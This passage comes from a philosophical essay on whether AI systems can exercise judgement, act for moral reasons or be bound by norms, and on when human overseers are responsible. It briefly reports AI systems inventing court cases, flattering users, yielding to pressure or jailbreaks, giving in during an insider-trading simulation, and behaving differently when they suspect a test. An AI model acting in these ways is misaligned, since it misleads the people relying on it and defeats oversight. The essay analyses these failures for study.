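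But a program can treat an apparent impossibility as a sign of error. Suppose the chance of a cup leaping by itself is 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance of a blink or a jostle that looks just like a leap is 10⁻⁵. If either would produce the same experience, the odds that Smith made a mistake are

10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹⁵ = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion to one. This calculation needs good estimates and a list of possible mistakes, but not concern about coffee. A language model that reads that the boy was born two years after starting school can likewise point out that one of the dates must be wrong. If someone tells it about the trickster, it can work out that the file is on the wrong stick.

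Smith would probably answer that the model is only comparing one representation with another. But the worker on the telephone is in much the same position, since she has a file and a teacher's words but cannot see the boy. Her supposed advantage is that she uses these to find out about him. Whether a model also does so depends partly on its behaviour, such as whether it asks for a missing fact or makes up a plausible one.

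Step 2 is the weak point, because caring is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a particular case right. Someone can be right about what matters to other people without caring about it. A bored pathologist may still identify a tumour correctly, while a devoted grandmother may insist that a sick child is fine because she cannot bear to think otherwise.

Caring may still explain why people keep getting cases right when nobody is checking. A worker who is worried about the boy will call the school again at four o'clock, even though no procedure requires it. A system with no such motive might stop once its answer looked finished. This is a good reason to test how AI systems behave without supervision, but training might make a system equally persistent even if it doesn't care.

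Smith also asks for "real-world threats to which the system is vulnerable", but being vulnerable is different from caring about someone else. A worker who fears for her job has something at stake, and that fear may lead her to send an investigator to every family so that nobody can blame her. Jaeger traced relevance to an organism's need to stay alive, but the boy needs someone who cares about his survival, and a machine anxious about its own survival might serve him worse.

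It is also hard to say what would count as caring. Keer could not tell which parts of Smith's account describe a mechanism and which are placeholders for a future theory. David Chapman, commenting under her review, guessed that Smith's main observation was that we don't clearly understand what "actually caring about the world" could mean. He thought this important and right. But if nobody knows what caring consists of, it is hard to be sure that a given machine lacks it or that no amount of training could produce it.

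### Moral zombies

One answer is that caring requires feeling. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, bases her argument on the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It screams when it touches a hot stove and feels no pain. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect people from injustice and sometimes betray its friends, all without empathy, guilt or shame. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble such zombies in some of what they do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

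1. A moral agent must understand what it means to harm someone.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents, however well they behave.

She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs do not move anyone to act morally without passions. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch. For a machine that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

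Véliz thinks some experience of pleasure and pain is essential, but we need not have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz also thinks that whoever believes algorithms feel pleasure or pain must provide the evidence.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the most detailed reply. She imagines a robot that is a moral agent but has no experiences. The robot could still have a third-person concept of pain. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is usually wrong, and how pain affects behaviour. We rely on such knowledge when we conclude that hurting an octopus is wrong, since we have no idea what being an octopus is like.

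Semler's best argument concerns how little experience Véliz requires. Suppose Mel has been sad but never depressed. If she tells a depressed friend that she understands because she has been sad too, the friend may reasonably object. Mel has to learn about depression by listening to people who have had it and noticing what it does to them. Semler asks what Mel's sadness contributes if she learns this way, and why a being without feelings could not do the same.

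Mel's own experience may have contributed to her understanding of her friend's depression. She knows what it is like to feel bad, so she can understand her friend to be saying that depression feels much worse. A being that had never felt anything might understand "bad" only as "what people try to avoid". Semler admits that her case is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. The people in her examples have all felt something.

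A separate question is which mistakes a being without feeling would make. To decide about the boy, the worker needs to know how frightened a six-year-old is likely to be alone at night, how long the effects last and how an investigation would affect his mother. Her memories of being frightened may help, but they may also mislead her if she was an unusually brave child. Much of the best evidence comes from other people's reports, which a machine can use too. If a machine underrates certain harms because it lacks feeling, comparing its judgements with those of people who have suffered them should reveal this.

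Some accounts of moral knowledge don't mention feeling. The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Semler follows, thinks understanding why an act is wrong consists in being able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in your own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Kantians hold that reason alone can tell us what morality requires. Paulina Sliwa thinks feeling is one of several ways we can come to see what makes an act wrong. On any of these views, Véliz's second premise needs more support than the fact that people usually learn about harm by being hurt.

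Psychopaths are a difficult case for both sides. They are often intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but they feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler replies that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or may have trouble governing their own behaviour. Either way, psychopaths show that a person can know what hurts others without being moved by it, so an agency that tested only a machine's knowledge of harm would miss something important.

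Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is true of the Allegheny score, but it no longer describes language models well. If a supervisor types that a neighbour stayed with the boy, the model may withdraw its recommendation. Véliz would say that the model still feels no pull from the reason. That may be so, but then her claim is about what happens inside the model rather than what people can get it to do.

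Even Semler does not conclude that conscious and non-conscious agents are interchangeable. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she supposes that engineers have built a machine that reasons well about morality and acts for moral reasons, but has no feelings. She argues that we should still sometimes prefer a person. Her reason is that some roles involve relationships, or forms of responsibility, that depend on being able to feel and to be wronged, not that the person decides better. A mother who has just learned that she may lose her son might need to talk to someone who can be sorry for her. That would be a reason to have a person make the phone call, whoever or whatever made the decision.

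### The official who stamps forms

Suppose an official has been approving housing applications for eight hours. He has stopped reading past the first page and stamps anything with a signature. He is not considering the applicants or checking whether the forms are accurate, and at this moment he doesn't give a damn. By Smith's definition, he is not exercising judgement.

Smith admits that people do not always live up to his ideal. He could say that the official still has the capacity for judgement and is failing to use it, but that capacity does not help a family that loses its home because he carelessly stamped a form. An indifferent machine that read every page might treat the applicants better. The case for putting a human in charge depends on how often people in that job exercise judgement, how well they do it, and whether their failures are worse than a machine's, and Smith's theory leaves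 these questions open.

Smith was also "terrified" that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgement, but he did not explain how to recognise those situations. Much of what people do at work is closer to reckoning, including adding up an applicant's income. Many decisions are both political and technical, so we can't sort them by saying that political decisions require judgement and technical ones only reckoning. For example, the score at which Allegheny's software defaults to an investigation is a technical setting, but it also determines which families investigators visit by default.

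Opinions about which tasks are mindless have changed before. In the eighteenth century, people regarded feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and the Marquis de Condorcet thought calculation was the basis of all thinking. After machines took over arithmetic, people came to see it as drudgery. Smith may be right that judgement is different, but a definition of intelligence that always includes whatever machines cannot yet do deserves some suspicion.

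A utilitarian would reject the distinction. She thinks choosing the right act means estimating the consequences of each option and picking the one with the best, and a machine might do that better than a person who favours her own friends. She still needs true information about people's lives, so she should want a system that detects when its data are wrong. But she has no reason to insist that the system also care, as long as it detects errors as reliably as someone who does.

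Smith would allow people to use a reckoning system only if they were prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data it relies on. Nobody can inspect billions of weights closely enough to do that. But the official's manager cannot inspect every step of his thinking either, so she has to rely on his record, his explanations and occasional checks.

### Calling someone back

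A better reply can be made on Smith's behalf. When people complain that public debate has become careless, Smith takes this as a sign that they have not forgotten what good judgement is. If a colleague reminds the official that there is a family behind the form, he may feel ashamed and start the pile again. A logistic regression cannot be shamed into reconsidering. On this view, people are bound by the ideal of good judgement even when they fall short of it, whereas a reckoning system does not aim at it at all.

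In *Dubito Ergo Sum*, Dörfler and Cuthbert make the related claim that morality requires the capacity to doubt oneself and that AI lacks it. One of their examples is from 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using the same trick each time. They argue that a program with any understanding of the game would have recognised the trick the second time.

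A program that keeps nothing from one game to the next cannot learn from a defeat, whatever it understood during the game. A brilliant player who lost his memory every evening might also fall for the same trick for two weeks. Systems that keep earlier results can revise them, as the model reading *Dracula* did when it corrected its first account of the ship's captain. Dörfler and Cuthbert accept that such failures show only what AI lacks at present, so their claim that AI cannot doubt itself needs a further argument.

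Developers can train a language model to check its work, and a user can ask it to look again. As with a human reviewer's overrides, rechecking helps only if most of the answers the model changes were wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 10 are wrong. Asked whether it is sure, it reverses 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones. It now has 13 wrong answers, even though it was six times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones nine to one, it would have to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer for rechecking to help. A model that changes its answer whenever someone sounds doubtful is responding to pressure rather than the facts, much like the models that repeated clinicians' mistakes.

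People respond to pressure too. The official may go back to the pile because he has remembered the families, or because the colleague who spoke to him is his manager's friend. If he remembered the families, he will probably read the next day's forms properly as well, whereas if he was worried about his manager, he will do so only while she is in the building. An agency can look for the same difference in a model by comparing how thoroughly it checks when told to, when not told to, and when nothing in its instructions suggests that anyone will read the result.

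## Acting for moral reasons and being bound by norms

Two officials may read a housing form properly and reach the same decision, one because a family needs a home and the other because his manager is watching. Only the first does the right thing because it is right. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) repeats an example about someone who gives Mary flowers. The same gift is generous if it is meant to cheer her up and spiteful if it is meant to make her boyfriend jealous.

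Some philosophers think a machine might do what is right but could never do it because it is right. A related claim is that machines cannot be norm-responsive, meaning guided by a standard they treat as binding rather than merely behaving in line with it. Either claim could be true even of a machine that made perfect decisions.

### A weapon that makes no mistakes

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer a second argument against autonomous weapons besides the one about codifiability. It runs roughly as follows:

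1. Whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such attitudes.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for any reason, let alone the right one.
5. So there is a moral objection to letting them decide whom to kill, however accurate they are.

Suppose a soldier shoots a sniper who is aiming at a medic. On one account of step 2, he acts for a reason because he believes the medic is in danger and wants to save her. On another, he acts for a reason because he takes her danger to count in favour of shooting. If step 3 is true, an autonomous weapon that shot the same sniper at the same moment would not be acting for a reason.

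Just war theory traditionally requires the leaders who take a country to war to have the right intention. In Step 1, Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to each soldier who kills. Dombrovszki doubts this, arguing that responsibility in an army lies mainly with commanders, so it may be enough if they give their orders with the right intention. Similarly, when a soldier fires a rifle, which has no reasons of its own, we ask only about the soldier's reasons.

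Purves and his co-authors would say that a rifle, unlike an autonomous weapon, doesn't choose its victims. Their objection to autonomous weapons would therefore apply to a landmine with sensors that let it spare civilians, because it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. They accept this strange consequence, and add that the mine with sensors might still be better overall.

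The mine is also a problem for step 3. If it doesn't really choose anyone, it is no different in this respect from an ordinary mine, and the objection should not apply. If it does choose, in a sense that matters morally, we can be less sure that it has nothing like a belief about who is standing on it.

### The sociopath and the racist

Purves and his co-authors support their first step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who eagerly joins a just war because the enemy belongs to an ethnic group he hates. The other is a sociopath who gets no pleasure from hurting people but doesn't see their suffering as a reason to hold back. He may have enlisted because he loves following orders. Both men attack only legitimate targets and use no more force than they need. Most people would still be uneasy about sending either of them, and the authors think we should be just as uneasy about sending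 the weapon.

That unease may partly be a fear of what a racist with a rifle will do next. It is hard to believe that he will always stop at legitimate targets, even when we are told that he does. If the unease is partly fear, it doesn't show that his reasons matter in themselves. The weapon in the argument never makes a mistake, so it gives no reason for that fear.

The racist soldier has a bad reason for killing, whereas the sociopath lacks a good one, and this difference matters for machines. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the objection "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They write that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern to avoid wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need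 a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that such weapons are preferable even to troops who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reason.

Whether that preference is sound depends on what the requirement is. Suppose that out of 100 soldiers, 70 kill for the right reasons, 20 without any moral reason and 10 out of hatred. If the rule is only that nobody may kill for a wrong reason, 10 of the soldiers break it, and none of 100 machines would. But Purves and his co-authors believe in "a positive requirement to act for the right reasons". By that rule, 30 of the soldiers and all 100 machines fail.

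Even then, they do not call for an absolute ban. Their objection is *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against using the weapon but other reasons can outweigh it. They say this could happen if the weapons were significantly better than soldiers morally, for example because they made fewer mistakes. In Philosophical Disquisitions' example of the slow soldier and the more accurate machine, the machine would pick 15 fewer wrong targets in every 100 attacks. Someone who still preferred the soldier would have to think his reasons were worth the lives of the extra people he killed by mistake.

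Driverless cars sometimes face lethal choices too. Purves and his co-authors reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely face such choices, though they would not be very worried if their argument also counted against cars. Dombrovszki thinks the distinction between cars and weapons fails. If the objection applies to cars, a large enough fall in deaths and injuries would outweigh it there too.

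### What it takes to have a reason

The argument also depends on what beliefs and desires are. Skerker and his co-authors write that beliefs and desires probably require consciousness. Many philosophers instead define a desire by what it disposes someone to do. On a narrow version, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. A wider version adds being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reports that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini distinguish these two versions and argue that AI systems may have beliefs and desires without being conscious.

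Suppose an AI agent at the hotline is trying to find out who was with the boy. It looks up his grandmother's address, discovers she has moved, and tries the school's emergency contacts. On the narrow view, the agent wants to know who was there, and it believed the grandmother lived at the old address until it learned otherwise. On the wider view, it can want something only if it can feel pleased. The agent's behaviour is the same whichever view is right, so watching it more closely won't settle the question.

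Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply their argument to some systems that already exist. The weapons that Purves and his co-authors had in mind were much narrower, and could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness. Purves and his co-authors also denied more generally that AI can have the attitudes that acting for a reason requires. But someone who accepts the narrow view of desire can agree with them about the weapons of 2015 and disagree about a current agent.

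Acting for a *moral* reason takes more than a belief and a desire. The agent might recommend a visit because the boy is in danger, or because it has learned that supervisors like such recommendations. The philosopher Zacharus Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that responds to moral reasons as competently as people do by deferring to human moral opinion. He counts this as a response to the reasons themselves, but he doubts that it justifies much optimism about artificial moral agents, since a responsible agent may have to do more than defer. A similar doubt applies to language models, because they learned about morality from people's writing, and to a new worker who sends an investigator only because her supervisor always does.

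*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) sets a higher standard, also without requiring consciousness. For an AI to have ethics of its own, it would have to work out its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found conflicts among them. Lu thinks no current language model does this, partly because a model produces moral statements by predicting the next piece of text. That reason is weak, because it describes only the model's output. But it is fair to doubt that current models arrive at their principles independently, because their developers put much effort into choosing those principles.

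### Sarma's argument from training

A different in-principle argument does not mention feelings at all. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that the usual way of training language models makes it impossible for them to be norm-responsive. In this method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and gives each answer a single number. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers. Sarma's argument goes like this:

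1. To be governed by a norm, a system must have limits that it does not trade off against anything else.
2. It must also have an alarm that stops it when such a limit is under threat, without first calculating whether stopping is worth it.
3. Training by reward combines every value into one score, so any value can be traded for enough of another.
4. A system trained in this way always produces the output with the highest score, so it can change course but never simply stop.
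5. So such a system cannot be norm-responsive, however capable it becomes.

Sarma calls the first requirement "incommensurability" and the second "apophatic responsiveness". A lawyer who respects the truth does not weigh it against her client's gratitude. She won't cite an invented court case, and if she can't find a real one, she stops. In 2023 lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the program whether the cases were real and been told that they were. Sarma thinks the program was working as designed, producing the kind of answer its training had rewarded.

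On this view, flattery and invented facts are permanent features of such systems. Developers can penalise invented court cases, but the same fault will reappear in medical records. Sarma describes the incompatibility as "modal, not temporal", meaning it holds at any date and any scale.

### What a trained network does when it runs

Step 3 is a fair description of training. If *θ* stands for all the model's weights and *J*(*θ*) for the average reward its answers receive, each round of training changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that increases *J*:

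*θ* → *θ* + *η*∇*J*(*θ*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. This does require a single number for each answer.

When someone later uses the model, the reward model is normally absent and *θ* no longer changes. The network calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. This procedure does not need to compare rewards. Sarma writes that nobody can scale their way "out of argmax", the operation of choosing the option with the highest score. But the score that the software can maximise at this stage is the probability of the next piece of text, and choosing the most probable piece leads to a refusal if that piece begins one.

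The software doesn't even reliably find the most probable answer. Suppose the first word is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. "Yes" has two equally likely continuations, so each full answer beginning with "Yes" has a probability of 0.3. "No" has only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Software that picks the most probable word each time will start with "Yes" and miss the most probable answer.

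Sarma's description fits some other systems better. AlphaGo, as Lu describes it, calculates which move will most raise its chance of winning, so it does maximise a score while it plays. A language model could also learn to predict what its graders would like and aim for that. But researchers would have to study the particular model to find that out, because it doesn't follow from how developers trained it.

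Training a system on a single score also need not make it trade one consideration against another. For example, someone could use one measure of error to train a network to tell odd numbers from even ones. If training succeeds, no other consideration will lead the network to classify 7 as even. Adding up mistakes over many examples to get the score does not require the trained network to add up considerations within each example.

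The same is true of some systems that do maximise a score. In Sarma's illustration, accuracy is worth 100 points and the user's satisfaction 10, and the system gives up accuracy once doing so earns 101 points of satisfaction. This cannot happen if satisfaction is capped at 10 points, because an accurate answer that annoys the user scores 100 and a false answer that delights him scores 10.

The limit weakens when the system is uncertain. An answer that is 92 percent likely to be accurate and delights the user has an expected score of 0.92 × 100 + 10 = 102, so it beats one that is certainly accurate and annoys the user. Sarma could fairly say that the system does trade accuracy after all. But people make similar trades. Someone who would never kill a child for money may still drive past a school to save five minutes and accept a tiny risk of killing one.

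### Brains, autopilots and alarms

Evolution also selected human brains by a single measure, roughly the number of surviving descendants. If being selected by one score rules out responding to norms, it seems to rule this out for humans too. Sarma replies that evolution produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". People have mechanisms that helped their ancestors reproduce, but these mechanisms operate whether or not they still have that effect. Someone who uses contraception, for example, is not maximising descendants.

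This account fits evolution well, but it also fits a trained network. Training shaped the weights, and the weights now govern what the network does. Sarma needs to explain why the distinction between what shaped a system and what governs it should apply to brains but not to networks. One of Sarma's suggestions is that anything a network represents still "resolves into a scalar value" when it generates text. But a nerve cell that moves a muscle also combines many excitatory and inhibitory signals, and then either fires or doesn't.

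Sarma illustrates the alarm with an aircraft in a storm. In this example, the instruments contradict each other, and the autopilot continues smoothly towards a meaningless solution, while the human pilot feels that something is wrong and stops. Real autopilots can behave differently. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off because the readings disagreed, and the pilots then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled.

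A device that stops at a limit without weighing anything, such as a fuse, is easy to build. Recognising that a norm is under threat is harder. Sarma insists that a system must do this without inference, because a monitor that reasons could itself go wrong and would need another monitor, and so on. But a monitor that doesn't reason can fail too, and a monitor can be useful without being perfect. If a model breaks a norm in 5 percent of cases and a separate monitor misses one violation in ten, violations get through in 0.5 percent of cases, provided the two do not tend to fail on the same cases.

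Sarma classes such a monitor, when it is a separate filter, as "external management" of a machine that still isn't bound by the norm. That seems right, since a guard who stops a thief from stealing doesn't make him honest. A refusal that the model itself has learned is harder to classify.

### Whether a learned refusal is a fixed limit

Sarma replies that if a learned refusal were a real limit, no prompt could shift it, so jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse) must work by making compliance score higher than refusal. But a jailbreak could instead work by getting the model to misclassify the request as one it is allowed to fulfil. Similarly, a guard who will never admit anyone without a pass may still admit a man with a forged one. He has not traded his rule for anything, because he didn't realise he was breaking it.

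An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose testers ask a model to falsify a family's record, and vary both the benefit on offer and how well they disguise the request. If *r* is the share of runs in which the model refuses, they could fit the equation

log(*r* / (1 − *r*)) = *a* − *b* × benefit − *c* × disguise.

If the model trades honesty for other things, *b* will be above zero, and the model will give in to a large enough benefit even when the request is obvious. If it has a fixed limit that it sometimes fails to recognise, *b* will be close to zero and only *c* will be large. In Libert and colleagues' insider-trading simulation, three models refused at every temperature, while DeepSeek V3.1 often gave in. This suggests that some models have firmer limits than others, but the test varied only temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and not the size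 of the profit.

Many human beings would fail the same test. Most people would falsify a record to save a thousand children, and some would be ashamed not to. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help a friend in an emergency may still feel bound by the promise and apologise for breaking it. So Sarma's first step is too demanding if it covers every norm. It is more plausible for a few norms, such as a ban on torture, though even there philosophers disagree about extreme cases.

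Sarma would not accept a good result as proof in any case. According to the paper, outside observation can establish that the alarm is absent but never conclusively that it is present, even in a human being. The behavioural test is therefore one-sided, because a model that gave in would confirm the theory, while one that held firm would count only as a good imitation.

Looking inside the network would be a fairer test of step 4, since that step is about how the system works. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that researchers can already alter a model's internal activity to find which premises contribute to its conclusion. Researchers could also look for a representation of expected reward and see whether changing it changes the model's choices. If models consistently chose by comparing expected rewards, step 4 would be roughly right about them. If researchers instead found a component that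 blocked an action whatever else favoured it, a model trained by reward would have the kind of limit that Sarma says it cannot have.

Sarma treats it as an open engineering question whether a different sort of machine could govern itself by norms. The in-principle claim covers only systems in which maximising a score determines every step, and nobody has shown that a language model is such a system.

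### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the question from political philosophy. John Rawls held that anyone with two moral powers counts as a full and equal member of society. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice. Someone who has it can understand and apply fair terms for living together, and normally wants to act from them "and not merely in accordance with" them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good, which is a view of what would make one's life go well.

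Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. For the second power, they imagine an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy, so her conception of her good doesn't include pleasure. A machine without feelings could similarly aim to learn as much as possible or to help the needy, and change its aims over time. A critic may object that nothing can go well or badly for such a machine. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes one disputed theory of wellbeing, and that Rawls meant his definition to be acceptable to people who disagree about such theories.

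The first power raises again the difference between doing right and doing it because it is right. Rawls worried about citizens who obey fair rules only while it suits them and defect when the balance of power changes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that what matters is how firmly someone keeps to the principles across different circumstances, not what the commitment feels like. Testers could put an AI system in the majority in one vote and the minority in another, and see whether it was equally fair in both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might behave differently because it realised it was being tested.

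Acting for moral reasons takes more than firmness. A shopkeeper with an incurable terror of the police might charge honest prices in every situation he will ever face, and still not be honest for honesty's sake. The same objection applies to one mechanism that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest, a monitor that intercepts unfair actions. They say it could play the part that moral motives play in people, but like the guard at the door, it only blocks actions from outside. Their better suggestion is to examine whether the principles themselves produce the system's behaviour. That is hard to establish for people too. Kant thought we can never be certain that we ourselves have acted from duty.

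They conclude that a future machine could have the two powers, but they do not think current AI systems have them, and they doubt that a language model's network could ever have them by itself. They expect a machine to acquire the powers only if someone deliberately designs it to. They also think the powers have to last over a lifetime, so a copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might not qualify. Lu's three conditions also describe a possible future machine. These arguments do not support letting a present system answer the hotline, but they do undermine the claim that no machine without feelings could ever act from a principle.

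### Moral worth

Purves and his co-authors connect their argument with the philosopher Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an act has moral worth if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Suppose the in-principle side is right, and no machine can act for moral reasons or be bound by a norm. Then a language model's decision to send an investigator has no moral worth, even though the same decision does when a worker makes it because a six-year-old should not be alone all night.

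The boy is equally safe in both cases. If acting without moral reasons led the model to make worse decisions elsewhere, such as in calls nobody reviews, the agency could look for those decisions and count them. If the decisions never differed, moral worth could matter only for its own sake, and perhaps it does. The boy's mother may want to know that someone acted out of concern for her son, just as Mary would want to know why she got the flowers.

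Purves and his co-authors accept that better decisions can outweigh a machine's failure to act for moral reasons, even when the decision is whom to kill, so that failure could hardly be decisive at a hotline. The hotline worker might not act for moral reasons either. If she orders a visit only because she is afraid of being blamed, her decision has no more moral worth than the model's.

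## When a human overseer can be held responsible

The hotline worker can fear blame that she doesn't deserve. Suppose a language model takes the teacher's call and recommends against a visit, the worker approves the recommendation, and the boy is badly hurt that night. Her name is on the decision, but whether she is responsible for it depends on what she knew and what she could have done.

### Knowledge, control and intentions

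Most philosophers think people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the pharmacy mislabelled lacks knowledge.

A human overseer is someone whose job is to monitor an AI system, check its outputs and intervene when needed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for doing this effectively:

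- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or what happens as a result.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and how to reduce it.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, whatever her intentions. They imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is a useless overseer but fully responsible for the results.

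To be held responsible, an overseer must have real causal power. A stop button that isn't connected to anything gives no control, and neither does an override that managers ignore by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one. So a hotline worker whose manager disapproves of every override still has the power to override, though the pressure is a reason to blame her less.

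Whether an overseer is responsible for an accident can depend on what she did beforehand. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer under the influence of drugs may lack self-control. But an overseer who was drunk when the accident happened is still responsible, because she could have stayed sober. The same applies to ignorance. A worker who had time to open the family's file but didn't is responsible for not knowing what was in it. If her manager had removed her access to the file, he would be responsible for her ignorance.

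### A reviewer with 29 seconds per case

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions a day, and one reviewer checks them all in an eight-hour shift. Even without a break, she has only

8 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 28.8 seconds

for each. The system gets 10 decisions wrong. She catches 60 percent of its errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct decisions. She therefore corrects 6 errors and introduces 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 new ones, so the day ends with about 54 wrong decisions instead of 10.

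If the developer improves the system until it makes only one error in 1,000, the same reviewer corrects 0.6 errors on an average day and still introduces about 50. The table adds an older, worse version of the system for comparison.

| System's errors per 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
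| 1 | 0.6 | 49.95 | 50.35 |

If the system's error rate is *e*, she reduces the number of errors only when

0.6*e* > 0.05(1 − *e*),

which means that *e* must be above 1/13, or about 7.7 percent. Only the old version makes that many errors.

Her work could still be worthwhile if the system's errors were much more serious than hers. If the system makes 10 errors per 1,000, each one she corrects would have to be more than 8 times as bad as each one she introduces. If it makes one error per 1,000, that error would have to be more than 83 times as bad. That might be true of a system that looks for bombs in luggage, but it seems unlikely for one that decides housing applications.

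The agency could have her flag doubtful cases for a colleague instead of overriding them herself. With 10 errors, she would flag about 56 cases a day, and the colleague would need about seven and a half hours to review them at eight minutes each. If the colleague always decided correctly, the errors would fall from 10 to 4. With the better system, she would still flag about 51 cases, and the colleague would spend almost seven hours a day to remove three errors a week.

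Suppose one of the four errors she misses leads to a tragedy. She would probably have noticed it if she had spent ten minutes on the file, as an investigator may point out. But at ten minutes per file, she would have finished 48 cases and left 952 unread. She could have caught any one of the errors if she had known which file to check closely, but she could not have given every file that much attention. The manager who set the quota could have calculated this before she started.

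She has more control over the 50 errors she introduces, because each time she changed a correct decision. But if nobody tells her how her overrides turn out, she cannot know that most of them are mistakes. The agency can find out by checking a sample, so it is responsible if it never does.

### What attention can be expected of an overseer

The 60 percent figure may be too high when errors are rare. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information and thinking about it. Sterz and colleagues report that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to attend to something else when the system is nearly always right. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, people develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

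Whether automation bias excuses an overseer depends on how others would do in her place. She is probably at fault if she is the one reviewer in twenty who approves everything without reading it, but the fault is in the job if nearly all of them stop paying attention by the afternoon. An agency could find out which is the case by planting known errors among the real cases and seeing how many its reviewers catch. This would give it a standard based on what conscientious people can do.

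Few organisations seem to have such evidence before they appoint overseers. Ben Green's 2022 study of 41 policy documents, which Sterz and colleagues discuss, found that governments rely on human oversight despite little evidence that people can provide it. Green wants agencies to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Otherwise, a human's presence may only make a flawed system look acceptable.

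People sometimes catch a machine's errors, as the Allegheny workers did when a software fault distorted the scores. Training on examples of system failures can help. So can asking people to form their own view before they see the system's answer, although this takes time and they tend to dislike it. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of such measures as inconsistent. They also point out that accountability can backfire, because an overseer who must write a report after every override may stop overriding the system.

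### Fewer options, less responsibility

Another way to help an overseer is to remove her worst options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos of ten flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one.

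In the first nine flights, the AI always left the right action available. People with one option made better decisions than everyone else, as one would expect. But people with two options did not do detectably better than people with six, so the AI's support improved decisions only when it left people no choice.

In the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience a failure. Afterwards, people who had only one option felt less responsible than the others, less knowledgeable about the situation and less like a cause of the crash. Among the other groups, the number of options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

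Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she keeps a meaningful choice. They also warn that designers might leave in a pseudo-option to make her feel responsible. Their experiment shows how easily that could work, since participants with several useless options felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. The nine earlier flights, in which choices did matter, may have influenced their answers, but feeling responsible is still poor evidence of having had any control.

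The participants with one option could refuse it, but rejecting every action would not have saved the drone, and people did so in less than 2 percent of decisions. An overseer whose only button is marked "approve" is in much the same position. Her organisation can blame her for an accident that she had no way to prevent.

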